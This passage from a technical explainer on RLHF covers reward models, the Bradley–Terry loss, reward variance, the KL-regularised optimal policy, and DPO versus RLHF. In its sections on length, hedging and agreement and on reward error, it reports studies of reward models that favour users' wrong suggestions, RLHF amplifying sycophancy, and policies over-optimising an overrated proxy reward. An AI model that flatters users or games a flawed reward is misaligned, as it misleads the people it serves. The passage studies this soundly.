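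*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces part of the resulting instability to the identity behind baselines, which is that $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over samples from $\pi_\theta$. The identity fails when the samples come from a different distribution. If the generator gives the three answers probabilities of 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01 while the trainer computes 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, the average gradient with respect to the logits is the generator's probabilities minus the trainer's, (−0.02, +0.02, 0). Even a constant reward of 1 would then push the policy towards the generator's probabilities. An accurate baseline cancels this effect for a single action, but not for individual tokens, because the average advantage is not zero after a promising or unpromising opening.

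Score centering subtracts the unwanted average at each token. In experiments with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat the leading corrections based on importance sampling. Lambert reports that many leading laboratories privately say they use it.

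## How a reward model turns comparisons into a reward

The way a reward model learns from people's choices determines which features of its score carry information.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to compare responses instead of scoring each one on a scale. In early experiments, people had struggled to give consistent, fine-grained scores, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. Raters picked the best of four responses, so that they could judge more responses for each prompt they read.

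Comparisons are noisy too. When choosing among four responses, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired raters 38% of the time on positive sentiment and 46% on summaries.

A comparison records which response won but not why. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and that the user should check recent sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. A reward model could fit that preference by rewarding correctness, length or caution.

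### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual link between scores and choices is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $y_w$ is the response a person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, then

$$P(y_w\text{ preferred to }y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap grows. Training adjusts the reward model's weights $\phi$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the logistic loss

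$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Suppose the reward model gives two responses scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $\sigma(1)\approx0.731$. The loss is $-\log0.731\approx0.313$ if the person does prefer the first and 1.313 if they prefer the second. A gradient step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's by 1 minus the probability assigned to the person's choice. Each score therefore changes by 0.269 if the person prefers the first response and by 0.731 if they prefer the second. In the first case, the scores become 1.769 and 0.231, and the predicted probability rises to 0.823.

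If many people compare the same pair and a fraction $p$ of them choose the first response, these pushes cancel when the gap equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A 60% majority corresponds to a gap of 0.41, a 90% majority to 2.20 and a 99% majority to 4.60. The gap therefore measures how reliably one response wins, not how much better it is. Correcting an obvious typo may win nearly every comparison and produce a large gap, while a change that matters far more to users may split the raters and produce almost no gap.

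### A language model with one output

The usual reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. The network reads the prompt and the finished response, and its internal state at the last token is a vector $\phi(x,y)$, with 4,096 entries in a model such as LLaMA 7B. The last layer computes a weighted sum of those entries. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that training only that layer would be logistic regression on the difference between two responses' vectors. In practice, training adjusts the whole network.

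A reward model's performance depends partly on the language model it is built from. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several language models and found that they inherited the original models' strengths. Those built from Qwen 2.5 7B, which is good at mathematics, judged mathematics better than reward models ten times their size. The researchers also questioned the common practice of training for only one pass over the comparisons to avoid overfitting, since eight of their eighteen best reward models had made two passes.

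A newer kind, the generative reward model, keeps the next-token layer and writes out an assessment before giving its verdict.

### Shift and scale

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$ leaves these differences unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine $c(x)$. A reward model may score all responses to one prompt around 5 and all responses to another around −5, even if the second set is no worse.

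The constant does not affect the best policy, because it adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy does. It only adds noise to the gradient, and a separate baseline for each prompt, such as RLOO's, removes that noise.

Scale is different. Doubling every reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}[2r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=2\left(\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

and multiplying an objective by 2 does not move its maximum. The best policy for $2r$ and $\beta$ is therefore the best policy for $r$ and $\beta/2$. In the earlier two-response example, a policy that wrote A with probability 0.9 had an objective of 0.716 when A's reward was 1 and $\beta$ was 0.5. If A's reward is 2 and $\beta$ is 1, the objective is $1.8-0.368=1.432$, exactly twice as much, and the same doubling applies to every other policy.

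The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that scale depends on how consistent the raters are. If they agree more often, the gaps between rewards widen, and the same $\beta$ restrains the policy less. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this dependence by normalising the reward to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the reference model's responses. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, so doubling the reward leaves its advantages unchanged.

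### Accuracy depends on whose responses are compared

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. The responses in these comparisons normally come from the same models as those in the training comparisons. During reinforcement learning, however, the reward model scores the policy's responses, which change as training proceeds.

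Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured the difference. They used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality, and a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The table shows three of these and a sixth, which they made by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

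| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Half and half | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

A benchmark made from UltraFeedback responses would rank the third model above the first two, although it is the least accurate of the three on the text it would have to score. Even the first column covers only the policy before reinforcement learning. One way to address this is to collect fresh comparisons during training.

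### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

The last column of the table shows the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the policy's responses to a prompt. This is different from the noise in the gradient estimate. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the policy gradient depends on the distances between them.

Suppose a policy writes A and B equally often, and A is better. A reward model that scores them 1 and 0 produces a gradient of 0.25 on A's logit. One that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 ranks them just as accurately but produces a gradient of 0.005. Multiplying all its scores by 50 would restore the gradient, but the rest of its range may already cover responses that the policy hardly ever writes, such as gibberish at 0 and a brilliant answer at 1. Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on a common scale for this reason.

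"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance, measured across the policy's responses, to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, and the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another if it gives that policy's responses nearly equal rewards.

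In the experiment, the squeezed version of ArmoRM raised true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models. After one pass over the prompts with RLOO, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. Its correlation with an average of the two measures was highest, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was deliberately made perfectly accurate with nearly flat rewards, so the negative correlation should not be generalised. Accuracy still mattered later in training. With longer training on a learned reward, true reward levelled off sooner than with training on ArmoRM itself, and could fall. In a second experiment, with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

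*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar case with GRPO. An accurate judge with 8 billion parameters gave nearly constant scores within each group of four responses, while the scores from a judge with 1.7 billion parameters varied more and produced a better policy. The paper measured score variation on only eight groups per judge. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would enlarge these small differences without making them more informative.

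### Some errors matter more than others

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that an error's effect depends on how the policy gradient responds to it. If a response scores below the policy's current average, its probability generally falls, so it usually matters little whether the score is slightly too low or far too low. An error on a very improbable response also has little effect at first, but the guarantee that the effect stays small weakens exponentially the longer training runs.

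Some reward model errors help training. In the earlier example with three answers, C's probability fell from 0.01 to about 0.009 in five steps because B was improving faster. If C is the best answer and the reward model wrongly gives B a reward of 0 instead of 1, C's probability reaches about 0.013 after five steps and is still rising. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre but common answer can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time when the best answer is rare enough. Their proof uses exact gradients and a simplified policy, but they saw related behaviour in Qwen3-1.7B. When a prompt set two constraints and one was much easier, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one.

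### Length, hedging and agreement

The most damaging errors are systematic, because the policy can gain reward from them on many prompts at once. A bias toward longer responses is the oldest known example. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that RLHF's gains in that period came to a surprising extent from longer responses. The bias begins in the data. According to figures cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a rule that prefers the longer response matches 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and 57.7% in PRISM. This is only modestly better than chance, but the rule applies to over 96% of pairs, so a reward model can learn it easily.

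In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent. In the older one, built on the DeBERTa network, length and reward had a correlation of 0.61. Developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove the preference for longer answers, but on school mathematics problems, several of these models were more likely to score a wrong answer above a correct one when the correct one was wordy. All five also penalised expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

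To measure agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model judged correctly without a suggestion, then added the user's suggested answer to the prompt. An ideal reward model would favor the suggested answer 0% of the time when it is wrong and 100% of the time when it is right.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
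|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest score on RewardBench 2, but a user's mistaken suggestion changed its judgement on almost a third of the questions it could otherwise answer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, traced the effect from the reward to behaviour. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then used best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. As $n$ grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.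 They argue that the bias towards endorsement reflects raters' preferences, in which case a reward model that fitted the comparisons perfectly would also have it.

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that suppressing length may shift optimisation towards flattery or a confident tone, because these features occur together in the data.

### Do benchmarks predict the trained policy?

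RewardBench 2 tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them with one good response and three bad ones. Malik and colleagues compared its scores with how well reward models performed in best-of-n sampling and PPO. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-n performance with 16 samples was 0.87. In PPO, which they ran with 17 reward models, low benchmark scores did predict poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy, even if the reward model was near the top of the benchmark.

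The difference between the two uses is to be expected, because best-of-n needs only the order of the scores and leaves the model unchanged. A policy gradient also depends on the distances between scores, and its updates keep changing the responses being scored.

Later results for policy gradients are no more encouraging. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and found that a reward model's ranking accuracy correlated below 0.4 with the gain in true reward, and sometimes negatively. A version of the accuracy measure that ignored probably harmless errors usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. The study used another reward model as a proxy for true quality, although a GPT judge gave similar trends.

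In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one point. They used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Flawed reasoning in the reward models' written assessments may explain the difference. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons, such as praising bullet points where the real difference was empathy, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. Two reward models are too few to establish the cause, but they show that reward models with nearly equal accuracy can produce very different policies.

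### One score for people who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a shared scale of quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) object in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that this compresses diverse, context-dependent values into a single number, and that optimisation then exploits what that number leaves out.

If 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, the fitted reward gap between A and B is 0.41. The gap would be the same if everyone preferred A but chose B by mistake 40% of the time, so the reward model doesn't distinguish lasting disagreement from measurement error. With a small enough $\beta$, the best policy produces A almost every time, even if 40% of people prefer B.

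Sometimes no set of scores can match the raters' preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. Scores that matched these results would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it wrongly predicts an even split on every pair.

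One reply is that a policy has to produce some response, so any method must settle the disagreement. Even a richer representation of people's values would need a rule for choosing between A and B. This is a good defence of using a single number at the final step, but not of RLHF's default rule, in which the balance between conflicting preferences depends on who happened to be hired and which pairs they saw.

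A reward model's score can depend on the user as well as the response. If the prompt $x$ includes information about the user, the same formula can rank response A first for one user and B first for another. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores predict the quality of policies from best-of-n and PPO better than other benchmarks do. Including user information works for matters of taste, where each user can have a different answer, but it does not help when one response affects several people or when a user wants agreement with a false belief.

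Some of the disagreement is noise, as the 60% agreement among Ziegler's team suggests. Separating this noise from lasting differences between raters requires repeated judgements and a record of who made them. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five different raters to measure agreement, but the standard loss pools all the choices and ignores the raters' identities.

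## The KL-regularised objective and its exact solution

For a given reward model and β, the objective of the reinforcement-learning stage has one best policy for each prompt, given by an exact formula. Nobody can compute this policy in full for real text, but the formula shows the policy that training approaches if it runs long enough. Two popular methods that avoid reinforcement learning are also based on the formula.

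### Deriving the best policy

Take one prompt $x$ and let $\pi$ be any assignment of probabilities to responses, whether or not a real network could produce it. The derivation, which Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give for a general reference policy, turns the reward and the penalty into a single KL divergence. Taking out a factor of $-\beta$ and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

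$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would already be a KL divergence if the denominator summed to 1 over all responses. It usually doesn't, so we divide it by its sum, $Z(x)$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

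The objective then becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The maximum of the objective is therefore $\beta\log Z(x)$, and only $\pi^*$ reaches it. Any other policy has a lower value, by $\beta$ times its reverse KL from $\pi^*$.

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. When $\beta$ is very large, the best policy is almost the same as the reference model, while a $\beta$ close to zero puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring responses. In the earlier two-response example, where A has reward 1, B has reward 0 and the reference model gives each probability 0.5, the best policy at $\beta=0.5$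 produces A with probability 0.881. Its objective is 0.717, just above the 0.716 of the policy that produces A with probability 0.9.

$Z(x)$ is hard to compute for real text because it sums over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write continuations of 24 tokens, and its vocabulary allows about $10^{113}$ of them. To estimate the optimum in a test with a known reward, they sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by $e^{r/\beta}$. At larger KL divergences this required too much computation, because the continuations with most of the weight appeared too rarely in the sample.

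### Equal shaped rewards at the optimum

Substituting $\pi^*$ into the shaped reward gives

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}=\beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward cancels, so every response to the prompt has the same shaped reward. If one response had a higher shaped reward than the rest, making it more likely would increase the objective. This would also raise the response's log-ratio, and therefore its penalty, until its shaped reward was no longer higher.

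The policy gradient is also zero when all responses have the same shaped reward. The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own samples is zero, as in the proof for baselines, and multiplying it by the shared reward still gives zero. The penalty also depends on the weights, but its derivative only adds $-\beta$ times the same average. With $\beta\log Z(x)$ as the baseline, even a single sampled response gives an update of exactly zero.

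### How the formula magnifies a reward error

In the earlier three-answer example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3. Suppose their true values are 0, 1 and −2, so C is a rare, bad answer that the reward model overrates. The next table gives the best policy at four values of $\beta$. The last column gives the true value the best policy would have if the reward model had scored C correctly.

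| β | Probability of C | Reverse KL | Proxy reward | True value | True value with correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.010 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.108 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.537 | 1.97 | 1.99 | −0.69 | 0.83 |

At $\beta=1$ the probabilities are 0.322, 0.570 and 0.108. The shaped reward of C is $3-\log(0.108/0.01)\approx0.62$, and A and B have the same value.

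As $\beta$ falls, proxy reward keeps rising, but true value peaks at about 0.43 when $\beta$ is near 1.8. Below about 1.05, the optimal policy has lower true value than the reference model. At first, true value improves because most of the probability that leaves A goes to B, while C gains little because its reference probability is only 0.01. But C's factor of $e^{3/\beta}$ grows much faster than B's $e^{1/\beta}$, and C overtakes B when $\beta$ falls to about 0.55.

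An error of size $e$ in one response's score multiplies that response's odds against any other by $\exp(e/\beta)$. C's error is 5, so the factor is 12 at $\beta=2$, 148 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.5$. With correct scores, $\beta=0.5$ would have been the best of the four values. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also treats RLHF as exponential tilting and shows that the tilt can amplify the error when the learned reward does not match true quality. He finds that the tilt improves welfare when the objective is stable and aligned, but reduces flexibility when people's objectives differ or may change.

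### The reference model as a prior

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and then rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Training reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$, so it is a form of variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to a posterior that is too hard to compute.

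This interpretation gives a reason for the penalty even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. Without the penalty, the best policy would write only the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues argue that a language model should remain a distribution over many responses, and the prior preserves that variety.

The Bayesian view also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. A run can fail because $\pi^*$ is a bad target or because training ends far from it, and these failures need different remedies. In the three-answer example at $\beta=0.5$, the target is bad, so a better optimiser would make the policy worse by bringing it closer to $\pi^*$.

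Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, approximate $\pi^*$ without training the model or accessing its weights. They run several copies of an agent in parallel and train a small separate network to predict each copy's future reward. At chosen steps they drop the less promising runs and duplicate the better ones. With enough copies and an accurate predictor, the surviving runs behave like samples from $\pi^*$. The method beat prompting on three tests, which involved online shopping, science experiments and crafting items in a game. With more computation it also beat training with GRPO. In practice, however, they may keep only the best run, which makes the method a search for high reward rather than a fair way to sample from $\pi^*$.

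Korbak and colleagues ask whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, whereas a method that minimises a forward KL to the target, without reinforcement learning, does about as well as RLHF. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence. Their argument strongly supports keeping the KL term, but it doesn't favour one algorithm over another, since a policy gradient is still a practical way to minimise the reverse KL.

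The comparison with evidence also has a weakness. Someone weighing evidence would normally consider how reliable its source is, but the formula does not adjust scores for the reward model's reliability. A score of 3 at $\beta=1$ multiplies C's probability by about 20 before rescaling, even if the reward model was not trained on any response like C.

### What the exact solution leaves out

The formula describes the policy at the end of an ideal training run, but real runs stop earlier. Ziegler and colleagues compared trained policies with their estimate of the optimum and found a significant gap after two million sampled continuations, the number used in their main experiments. Much longer training closed most of the gap.

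On the way to the optimum, training can pass through policies that the formula does not give for any $\beta$. In the three-answer example, five exact gradient steps from the reference model, with $\beta=0.5$ and a learning rate of 1, give B a probability of 0.72 and C only 0.011. This policy has a true value of 0.70, compared with −0.69 at the optimum. B's probability rises long before the reward model's error has much effect, because C is still rare. Two runs with the same $\beta$ can therefore produce very different policies if one stops earlier.

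The derivation also lets $\pi$ be any distribution, but a network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, and changing one weight affects many responses. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior $\pi^*$ may lie outside the set of distributions a language model can represent. Training can then at best find the representable policy with the smallest reverse KL from $\pi^*$.

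They list two further gaps in the Bayesian view. It offers little guidance on settings such as $\beta$, and it did not yet explain why expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, as Bai and colleagues observed in 2022. The exact solution does give this relationship for small departures from the reference model. If the scores of the reference model's responses have standard deviation $s$, the best policy gains about $s^2/\beta$ in reward at a KL of about $s^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is about $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. In the three-answer example at $\beta=2$, this predicts a gain of 0.17, and the actual gain is 0.18. The approximation does not cover policies far from the reference model or how the policy changes over the course of training.

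### Maximum entropy and soft Q-learning

The same formula appears in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an older approach that adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. The bonus is proportional to the entropy $H(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\pi]$, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. If the reference policy gives each of $N$ actions the same probability, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\log N-H(\pi)$$

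When the reference is uniform, penalising the KL is the same as rewarding entropy, because $\log N$ is constant. Do and colleagues therefore describe maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as the special case with a uniform reference. Such a reference would be useless for language because it produces random strings of tokens.

The older theory also shows how $\pi^*$ chooses individual tokens. The *soft value* of a partial response $s$ is

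$$V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big|\,s\big]$$

where the reference model completes the response. For a large $\beta$, the soft value is close to the average reward of those completions, and for a small one it is close to the best reward among them. At each position, $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference probability of a token by $e^{\Delta V/\beta}$, where $\Delta V$ is the change in soft value when that token is added.

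Suppose a response consists of two tokens, each A or B, and the reference model chooses each with probability 0.5. BB earns a reward of 1, all other responses earn 0, and $\beta=0.5$. The soft value is 0.477 before the first token, 0.717 after a B and 0 after an A. The best policy therefore writes B first with probability $0.5\times e^{0.240/0.5}\approx0.81$. It then writes a second B with probability 0.88, so BB has a probability of 0.71. The formula for whole responses gives the same number. The first B receives credit before any reward arrives because it makes the reward possible.

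The penalty also connects policy gradients with Q-learning, which Jaques and colleagues used to train their melody network. In the single-action case, let $q_\theta(y)$ be a prediction of the reward for response $y$. In *soft* Q-learning, the policy is the one that would be optimal if the predictions were correct, so $\pi_\theta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{q_\theta/\beta}$. Writing $v_\theta$ for $\beta$ times the log of the normalising sum, we can recover the prediction from the policy:

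$$q_\theta(y)=v_\theta+\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The prediction error $q_\theta-r$ is then equal to $v_\theta-R$, where $R$ is the shaped reward. If the responses come from $\pi_\theta$ itself, the gradient of half the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v_\theta-R)(\nabla v_\theta+\beta\nabla\log\pi_\theta)\big]=-\beta\,\nabla J_\beta+\big(v_\theta-\mathbb{E}[R]\big)\nabla v_\theta$$

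where $J_\beta$ is the KL-regularised objective. Its gradient has a minus sign because Q-learning minimises an error while RLHF maximises an objective. The number $v_\theta$ drops out of this first term because it acts as a baseline. The other term trains $v_\theta$ to predict the average shaped reward, as a critic does.

Schulman and colleagues prove the same equivalence for longer episodes. It holds only when the samples come from the current policy. They also built a Q-learning method that closely matched the learning dynamics of A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm with a critic, on Atari games.

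The exact solution also relates the penalty term $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to reward. At the optimum, this term equals a response's reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, so a language model and its reference can be used together to estimate reward.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this fact to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They took the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solved for the reward:

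$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is impossible to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training leaves an *implicit reward*, $\hat r_\theta=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy:

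$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of preference pairs. It needs only the policy and the reference model, whereas PPO needs four models, and it generates no text during training. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality, because for any set of Bradley–Terry preferences there is a policy that represents it.

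A gradient-descent step on this loss moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each gradient step makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The gradient is weighted by the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. This weight is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference model, and shrinks as the policy fits the comparison. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, removing the weight could make the language model degenerate.

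A small $\beta$ allows large changes from the reference policy. If people prefer one response 90% of the time, the fitted reward gap is 2.20. At $\beta=0.1$ the difference between the two log-ratios must then be 22, so the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one rise by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. Spread across two responses of several hundred tokens, this is a modest change per token.

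Rafailov and colleagues found that, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO has the same target as RLHF, so it is equally exposed to errors in the preferences. If the comparisons implied rewards of 0, 1 and 3 in the three-answer example, an ideal DPO run would produce the policies in the table.

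### Where DPO and RLHF diverge

The derivation of DPO assumes enough comparisons to determine the whole policy. Suppose the dataset compares only A with B, and B wins as often as a reward gap of 1 predicts. At $\beta=1$, the DPO loss is at its minimum for any policy in which the odds of B against A are $e$ times the reference odds. Probabilities of 0.358, 0.632 and 0.010 for A, B and C meet this condition, and so do 0.036, 0.064 and 0.900. The reverse KL is 0.12 for the first policy and 3.83 for the second, but the loss is identical because C appears in no comparison. An on-policy run that drifted towards C would sample it and incur the KL penalty.

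The DPO loss allows probability to leave both responses in a pair, and in practice the missing probability does not have to go to one bad answer. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) cites earlier work which found that DPO can make the preferred response less likely, as long as the rejected one becomes even less likely.

Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can also fail with unlimited, error-free comparisons if the policy cannot represent $\pi^*$. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the first response's probability lowers that of the second, which is the best. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third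 responses, but the other pairs are compared often enough to determine every reward.

DPO fits the common comparison by raising $\theta$. At $\beta=1$ the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the expected reward falls from 2 to 1.85. RLHF learns the three rewards separately and then searches for the best policy it can represent, which lowers $\theta$ and gives probabilities of about 0.09, 0.66 and 0.25 and an expected reward of 2.42. How often each pair appears in the data doesn't affect RLHF here, but it determines whether DPO raises or lowers $\theta$. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables so that the policy no longer has to fit every reward difference by itself. It consistently outperformed DPO on held-out human preferences.

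Learning a reward model can also be the weaker step. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Policy can represent π* | Policy cannot represent π* |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Equal | RLHF at least as good |
| Reward model cannot represent the true reward | DPO at least as good | Depends on the case |

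A project that pairs a small reward model with a much larger policy could fall in the bottom row. Shi and colleagues mention InstructGPT, which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a policy with up to 175 billion parameters. They also show that DPO can still fail with fresh samples when the policy is too limited.

A separate reward model can also learn more accurately than DPO from limited data. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. After $n$ comparisons, a reward model that exploits this has an error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. With 1,000 features, 10 of which matter, these are about $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants. DPO's policy combines the reward with the reference model's probabilities, which hides the reward's dependence on only a few features.

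*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) offers a related explanation for the same puzzle, with evidence that online training helps when judging a response is simpler than writing one. In that case, learning a simple judge first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple judge. The explanation depends on the task, since some responses are about as hard to judge as to write.

### Fresh samples for DPO

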